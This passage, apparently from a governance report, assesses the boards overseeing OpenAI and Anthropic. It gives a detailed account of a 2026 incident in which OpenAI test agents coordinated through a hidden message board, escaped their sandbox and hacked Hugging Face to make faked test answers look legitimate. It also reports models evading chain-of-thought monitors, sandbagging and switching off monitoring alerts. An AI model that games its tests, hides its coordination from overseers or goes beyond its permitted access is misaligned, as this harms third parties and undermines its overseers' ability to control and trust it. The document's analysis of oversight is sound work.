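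The company must also lend the Foundation, without charge, the employees, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Few boards have such a strong claim on a company's resources. To use it well, the Foundation needs someone who knows what to ask for and has time to review what the company provides.

Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive by September. This is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI could lend the committee staff without announcing it. Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit makes the criticism more plausible. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety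 research, Taylor indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer does not rule out help with oversight, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body that can halt the company's releases.

*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and says the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum does not mention staff for the committee. It obliges the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs and gives the Foundation's directors the final say, so those directors are largely responsible if the committee lacks help. There are also fewer independent critics on this point than there seem to be, because Whitmer helped write both of Not For Private Gain's reports and the report card cites the first.

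Kolter described a much larger body of expertise when he testified in court in May 2026. He said about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams for evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The committee can draw on their knowledge, but these safety staff are OpenAI employees, and the company's managers can reorganise or close their teams.

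OpenAI's managers have dissolved safety teams several times. *OpenAI Report Card* lists four: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. It says in one place that all four have closed since the restructuring, and in another that they closed over "roughly two years". The longer period must be correct, because Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified that her team and Superalignment ended in 2024, before the restructuring, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of the research.

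The closure of the Preparedness team affects the committee most, because that team tested models for dangerous capabilities. Kolter still counted it among OpenAI's safety groups in May 2026, but the report card says OpenAI dissolved it shortly before the Hugging Face incident in July. The tests may well have continued elsewhere in the company. Whether managers needed the committee's approval to close the team depends on the unpublished contract.

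The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Before the first report was due, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include who supports the committee, how it defines a safety decision and when it learned of each incident. The memorandum does not require any of these details.

### Two formal delays

Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said the committee's questions before a final review had held up releases many other times. He reported no resistance from the company.

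This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers bring to it. It also counts against the broad claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that the leading AI companies always resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest. It is hard to say how strongly it counts. Not For Private Gain could find no public account of when or why the committee stepped in, and the delays may have lasted days or months. Some may date from before the restructuring, because the committee has been able to delay models since 2024.

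The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays did them little harm. Investors and staff put pressure on the 2023 board only after it made a decision they could not accept, and nothing in Kolter's testimony suggests that his committee has made one like that.

### Nine directors on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. In July 2026 the Foundation added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board only. That board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

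The Foundation exists partly to oversee the company, so the nine shared directors are overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is "effectively meaningless". Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that overlapping boards are common in corporate groups and that conscientious directors could make this arrangement work, but he would have preferred only about two shared members. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in the directors' different duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to run.

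On safety, a director's duties on the two boards conflict less than they seem to, because the mission-only rule applies on both, so a director voting on a dangerous model must ask the same question in either role. The two roles still divide a director's attention and sympathies. Someone who spends most meetings on revenue, data centres and a stock market listing may come to see a delay as the company's managers do.

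Directors' business interests may add to that. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors before Christiano's arrival with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in companies that deal with OpenAI, including the fusion developer Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer.
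- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince lead banks that buy OpenAI's products.

*OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to investigate the deal. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had already told LAist that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

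OpenAI describes all the directors it lists except Altman as independent. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be neither employees nor managers and to have no interest that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. The ties that critics list therefore show that the requirement is weak, not that OpenAI breached it.

Some ties also matter more than others. A bank that buys ChatGPT has little to gain from a reckless release and could suffer from one. An owner of Cerebras shares gains if OpenAI grows quickly and buys more chips. D'Angelo's interests matter most for safety, because he was on the committee when OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract. In his favour, he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 while running Quora.

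The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and roughly $190 billion after a funding round in March 2026, by Not For Private Gain's estimate. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The group fears this could lead the committee to favour speed. The directors would not keep the money, which pays for medical research and other charitable work. This makes the temptation harder to recognise, because a director could sincerely count those grants as part of the mission.

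### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight.

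Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before a deadline. Delaware had asked for at least two directors who served only on the Foundation's board, and Kolter and Christiano now meet that number. California's memorandum says that one "current" director besides Kolter would serve only there. Read literally, this meant that someone already on both boards would leave the company's, reducing the number of shared directors by one. OpenAI's description of its structure also mentioned a director who would "transition". In 2025, however, Whitmer had read the wording as allowing a newcomer, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement. The committee probably gained more from a second AI researcher than it would have from moving an existing director.

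Christiano (2026) explained why he joined in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. The figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, although he warned that they express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

He gave two reasons for the estimates. First, AI may soon do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Better systems would then build still better ones, and half a year could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Second, developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk is not just theoretical.

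He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take national and international coordination. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has given outsiders little that they can verify.

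Christiano is well placed to judge what managers tell the committee, though he too has other work. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. He will take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work that concerns OpenAI.

He and Kolter can also be outvoted. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board. The two would need four more votes for a majority on the Foundation's full board. The restructuring agreements do not protect them from removal either. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice when the committee's members change.

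Christiano's best protection may be the attention his departure would attract. Confidentiality would limit what he could say about a particular model, but he has already published his estimate of the danger. If he resigned soon after a disputed release, the attorneys general would have good reason to ask why.

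## The Hugging Face incident and the release of GPT-6 Astra, 2026

OpenAI's new board faced its first public test in July 2026, with the break-in at Hugging Face, before Christiano joined the committee in September. OpenAI then slowed work on its next main model, GPT-6 Astra, rated it as posing a greater risk of cyberattacks than any of its earlier models, and released it on 3 September.

The agents that broke in were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards used in customers' versions. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part.

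### Three warnings before the breach

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in a shared software service on 12 May. Two weeks later, some of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level access to it. They closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

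Two groups of employees had therefore come across the message board before the breach. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed or why it mattered, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 8 July the agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

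OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The groups identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had a way to produce the answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look honestly obtained. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

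Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's agents were still active inside its research network, where they eventually read 956 stored secrets. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to start shutting the tests down. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended.

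OpenAI already ran monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Some safeguards would have spoiled the tests by stopping the models from attempting attacks, but a monitor that only watched would not have, so the need to measure full capability does not explain its absence.

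### What the directors knew

OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. Its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) mentioned neither the May observations nor the June alert. Three days later, as other AI executives demanded details, OpenAI said its review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune (2026). An update on 28 July added that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services. At a security conference in early August, staff described the message board. The technical report, published on 26 August, disclosed the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

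The committee knew of the incident by 21 July, because OpenAI wrote that day that it was regularly briefing the members on its new security controls. OpenAI has not said when the briefings began. It has also not said whether any director heard about the agents in May, on 27 June or after the July outage, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence either way. The technical report says that teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response. It describes only the committee's general role, in a sentence at the end.

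The directors probably knew nothing before 19 July. If the leaders responsible for security incidents had not grasped what the agents were doing, they could hardly have told the board. The committee had the legal power to demand safeguards but no reason to use it. Its four part-time directors could have asked earlier for a rule that staff must report any agent that left its sandbox, but it is hard to blame them for missing what the security team also missed.

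OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which warnings staff must escalate and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules address the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI's public descriptions of them do not specify when anyone must tell the directors.

The outside investigation did not cover this question because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which began after staff had handled all three warnings. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their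 report is good evidence about how the agents behaved during the incident, but OpenAI kept the review of how it handled the warnings in-house.

### Astra's delay and release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that it had voluntarily told the White House. A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

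OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and this is true of the released model. However, an internal model from the same family, with different later training, did take part in the trouble inside OpenAI. On 19 July, it used material that other agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the shared software service.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for future versions of Astra. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI restarted it two days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

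OpenAI may have closed its Preparedness team later than *OpenAI Report Card* suggests. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI decided to close the team a few days after disclosing the incident. The later date looks worse for the company, although other staff evidently took over the testing.

They found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical and, in the same post, concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra went on general release two days later, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend that access to people who defend computer systems.

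The safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra to attack others, and stop Astra from attacking others unprompted. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly and made it stricter still with accounts that looked risky. In a set of requests meant to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To prevent unprompted attacks, OpenAI changed the training and added monitors that can halt a running task. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with bait to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in its customer version, took the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra took it in none.

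These are large improvements, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself and based the second on an incident it had already studied. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* also warns that future incidents may look different.

OpenAI also disclosed a serious weakness on the day of release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI believed that chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the July attack early, and this safeguard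 works less well on Astra.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had no written standard for this decision. OpenAI's safety framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, because the company had promised to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would update the framework, but rated Astra Critical before doing so. Managers therefore chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient within the same few weeks. As a result, the committee could not check the managers' judgment against a standard agreed earlier, under less pressure.

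### No public record of a committee decision

In its posts of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI describes what "we" concluded about Astra and does not mention the board or the committee. Since the committee can halt a release, it presumably approved this one or at least chose not to block it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the members voted, what evidence they saw or whether anyone objected. It is also not known whether the committee asked for the August delay or only heard about it from managers.

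Kolter described two formal delays in court, but he testified in May, three months before OpenAI slowed Astra, so neither delay concerned that decision. By the time Christiano joined, Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of its approach to safety, according to InternetUA. In November 2025, he had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (Fortune, 2025). The public learned of the two delays only because he testified in Musk's lawsuit.

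Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of Astra's abilities could help attackers, but the date and result of a vote could not help them. Christiano joined six days after the release, too late to help Kolter judge Astra, so his arrival does not show what the committee thought of it either.

### Later disclosures

In early October, OpenAI reported more incidents, in which agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

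On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the Foundation. He alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators of more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta had indeed reported that their own models broke into real systems during tests.

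One allegation in the complaint bears directly on the August reforms. On 20 September, an agent allegedly left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the alert was in the most severe class, staff far exceeded their 30-minute limit. But OpenAI may have ranked it lower, because contacting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company.

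### Did the system work?

OpenAI's defenders can fairly point to the Astra delay. The company became concerned about Astra through its own tests, and it slowed down before any authority had ordered it to, while preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. Axios suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training, arguing that a developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. Astra also reached customers with stronger protections than any earlier OpenAI model.

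The order of events supports a less flattering account, in which OpenAI was more unwilling than unable to slow its internal work before July. It paused training only after Hugging Face had made the attack public and OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Staff had already found a serious breach of OpenAI's own service by the time of the outage in early July, yet they made repairs and resumed testing in two days. OpenAI had the monitors in May but chose not to run them on these tests, and it believes that the safeguards it already gave customers would have prevented the attack.

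This account fits the two-week training pause better. The August delay is harder to judge, because the framework required safeguards for a Critical model even without an incident, so OpenAI might have delayed Astra anyway. But it made the decision less than three weeks after admitting the attack, when customers and officials were watching closely. Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena by late August, and Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency. Nobody can tell how careful the same managers would have been without that scrutiny.

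The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little. Only 27 days passed between the August notice and the release, though the actual delay may have been longer or shorter, since OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date. A board that accepts a delay of a few weeks may still yield to commercial pressure when safety requires a year.

Both accounts are mainly about managers. If the committee had forced the delay, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since that would be the best available proof that the Foundation controls the company on safety. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that managers took the lead, because the committee has never disclosed much.

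### Outside assessors inside the company

On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under an accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's promise.

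Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

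Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

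This improves on the six days that METR and Redwood had in the summer. Assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records over several months, and OpenAI cannot suppress a conclusion just because it is embarrassing.

The investigators' access is also much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR had proposed a broader assessment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed one was "less expansive". Mother Jones concludes that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject decides much of what the investigators see.

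Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives anyone who wants to report a manager's mistake good reason to stay away. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

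The reports could give the committee useful technical evidence that OpenAI's managers did not write. But the four assignments concern models, training and monitoring tools. None covers how an employee's warning reaches a manager and then a director. An assessor with access to Slack might have come across the discussion on 27 June, when the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

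## Anthropic's trust, its founders' vote and its safety promises

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before its board dismissed Altman. They formed a for-profit public benefit corporation whose board answered to stockholders, rather than copying OpenAI's nonprofit. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who could elect some of the directors and eventually most of them. Just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the founders also received a single special share with slightly more than half of the stockholders' votes.

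Anthropic presented the trust in 2023 as the remedy for a gap in the law of public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors may weigh the public's interests but answer only to stockholders. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Customers and suppliers can bargain over how a company's conduct affects them, but someone harmed by a misused model may have no contract with Anthropic through which to do so. The trust would be a new kind of stockholder, with votes but no money at stake, and would have to consider that person's interests alongside those of investors.

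### Five trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired the trust. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

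Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointing new trustees and consider their views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has a say, but no veto, in who joins the body that elects most of the directors who oversee him. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

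Shah still chairs the trust. Its later members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined on 21 October 2026, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put growing pressure on the whole structure.

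These are distinguished people, but unlike Christiano, none of the newcomers made a career in AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Governance expertise may be enough for choosing directors, since a trustee can recognise a careful and independent-minded person without understanding how Anthropic trains its models. It is less adequate for the trust's other task, advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk.

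### What the trustees can find out

The trustees have a contractual right to information. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, including the company's resources. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly and greatly exceed the benefit.

This right is broad, but the trustees must know what to ask for. Like Anthropic's directors, they would have had no reason to demand the test transcripts in which the company later found that Claude had accessed outside systems without authorisation.

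Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trust could then ask its directors to object. Neither the post nor Anthropic's 2023 account mentions notice before a model goes on sale, when a warning would probably matter most.

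The trustees cannot manage the company or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in everyday commercial decisions. It expected them to consider longer-term questions, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. But launching a new model is an everyday commercial decision, and it is also when the results of those tests matter.

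If the trustees neglect the trust's purpose, Anthropic can go to court to enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. But investors have little reason to sue trustees for being lax about safety, just as they have little reason to sue lax directors, so the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages trustees from being cautious. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general who act for the public.

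### A late addition for the founders

Anthropic drafted its prospectus seven times before publishing it, and later released all the drafts. The first draft gave the founders no special share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's reading of the drafts. A later draft added one share of Class F stock, held by a separate company that the founders own together.

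The Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of any director whom the trust does not elect. It has no economic value. Public investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Anthropic can issue any number of these without diluting the founders' majority. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote inside the founders' company, so four of the seven can direct the Class F share. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes.

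The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It lasts until the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, and then for another 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. With only three founders left, two of them could decide any ordinary stockholder vote. After the share ends, the board becomes staggered, with only some seats up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow down any new stockholder who wanted to replace the directors.

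The case for founder control is that the founders know the technology and have said for years that it is dangerous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that an early version of the prospectus called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Requiring a majority of the seven founders is also a better check than giving a single founder the same votes.

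But the founders have a great deal of money at stake and the trustees have none. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and unvested stock. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The share pledged to charity can also make growth seem like a good cause, as the OpenAI Foundation's stake can.

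### A vote on a seven-seat board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects the directors for a majority of the authorised seats, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These are called Class T directors, after the trust's special class of stock. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust elects four directors and the founders, through their 50.1%, elect the other three.

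Other accounts of the seventh seat are more complicated. Mowshowitz calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest, and according to some reports the trust and the founders' side must both agree on who fills it. The prospectus allows for this because it counts all the Class T seats towards the trust's majority, but gives the trust only "generally" the authority to elect and remove the directors who hold them.

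The difference matters in a close vote. Suppose that managers want to release a model, the trust's directors want to stop them and the other three directors side with the managers. The outcome then depends on who holds the remaining seat:

| Situation | Directors elected by the trust alone | Directors elected by other stockholders | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trust seat vacant, as in October 2026 | 3 | 3 | The chief executive, who could break a tie |
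| The trust fills four seats freely | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| One of the four needs both sides' agreement | 3 | 3 | The jointly chosen director |

If the founders and the trust must agree on the seventh director, the founders cannot appoint an ally, but they can refuse the trust's candidates. The seat would probably go to a moderate whom neither side fears, or stay empty. A tied vote favours the managers, because halting a release requires a majority, and without one they can go ahead.

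The first situation in the table has occurred. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston cites this announcement when he asks whether the trust has the influence that Anthropic promised it by September 2027. The majority lasted a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another director the trust had appointed, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops.

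That left Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell as the trust's three directors. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred stockholders had elected. Under the certificate then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three. The trustees could have ended this by filling a vacant seat they had the right to fill, and loops urged them to.

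Counting seats like this probably overstates the trust's control, even when every seat is full, because the directors it elects don't have to follow its instructions. They owe the same duties as the other directors, including a duty to consider investors' financial interests, and they may agree with Amodei. The trust can remove a director, but that takes time, and a model release may be only days away.

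To dismiss Amodei, the trustees would also have to work through their directors, either persuading them to do it or replacing them with people who would. In 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus either.

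### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers gave stockholders a way to undo it. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and the stockholders could amend the arrangement by agreement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without any trustee's consent, and the required share of votes would rise as the trust gained seats.

Morley and colleagues defend this as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. They call the trust a modest experiment, and Anthropic argued that few people get such a novel design right on the first attempt. The caution is fair, because five people with no stake in a company and permanent control of its board could ruin it by mistake, and OpenAI's first board came close. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was developing the trust, told TheWrap that the founders wanted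 stability and did not want the company to fall apart. She still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there.

Neither account gives the size of the supermajority. In October 2026, loops looked for an override in the certificate of incorporation and found none. The only provision for converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published the voting agreement, which loops thought might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way.

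The share sale changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now giving that power to the founders and employees together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reports that those votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. The Class E stock disappears when the Class F share does.

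This protects the trust against outside investors, because nobody can assemble a majority of the general stockholder vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could not buy enough shares to abolish the trust. But the founders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, now hold the override. Fried and Reiter valued investors' power to remove such directors as a protection against recklessness, and ordinary investors have little of that power left after the listing.

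Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a dangerous model, and he and his sister wanted to reverse the decision. If a dismissed founder kept his vote, they would need two of the other five founders to direct the Class F share. They would then need the employees' votes. OpenAI's staff could back Altman only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could vote instead, which would do less damage to the company but would be no better for the directors who had dismissed Amodei.

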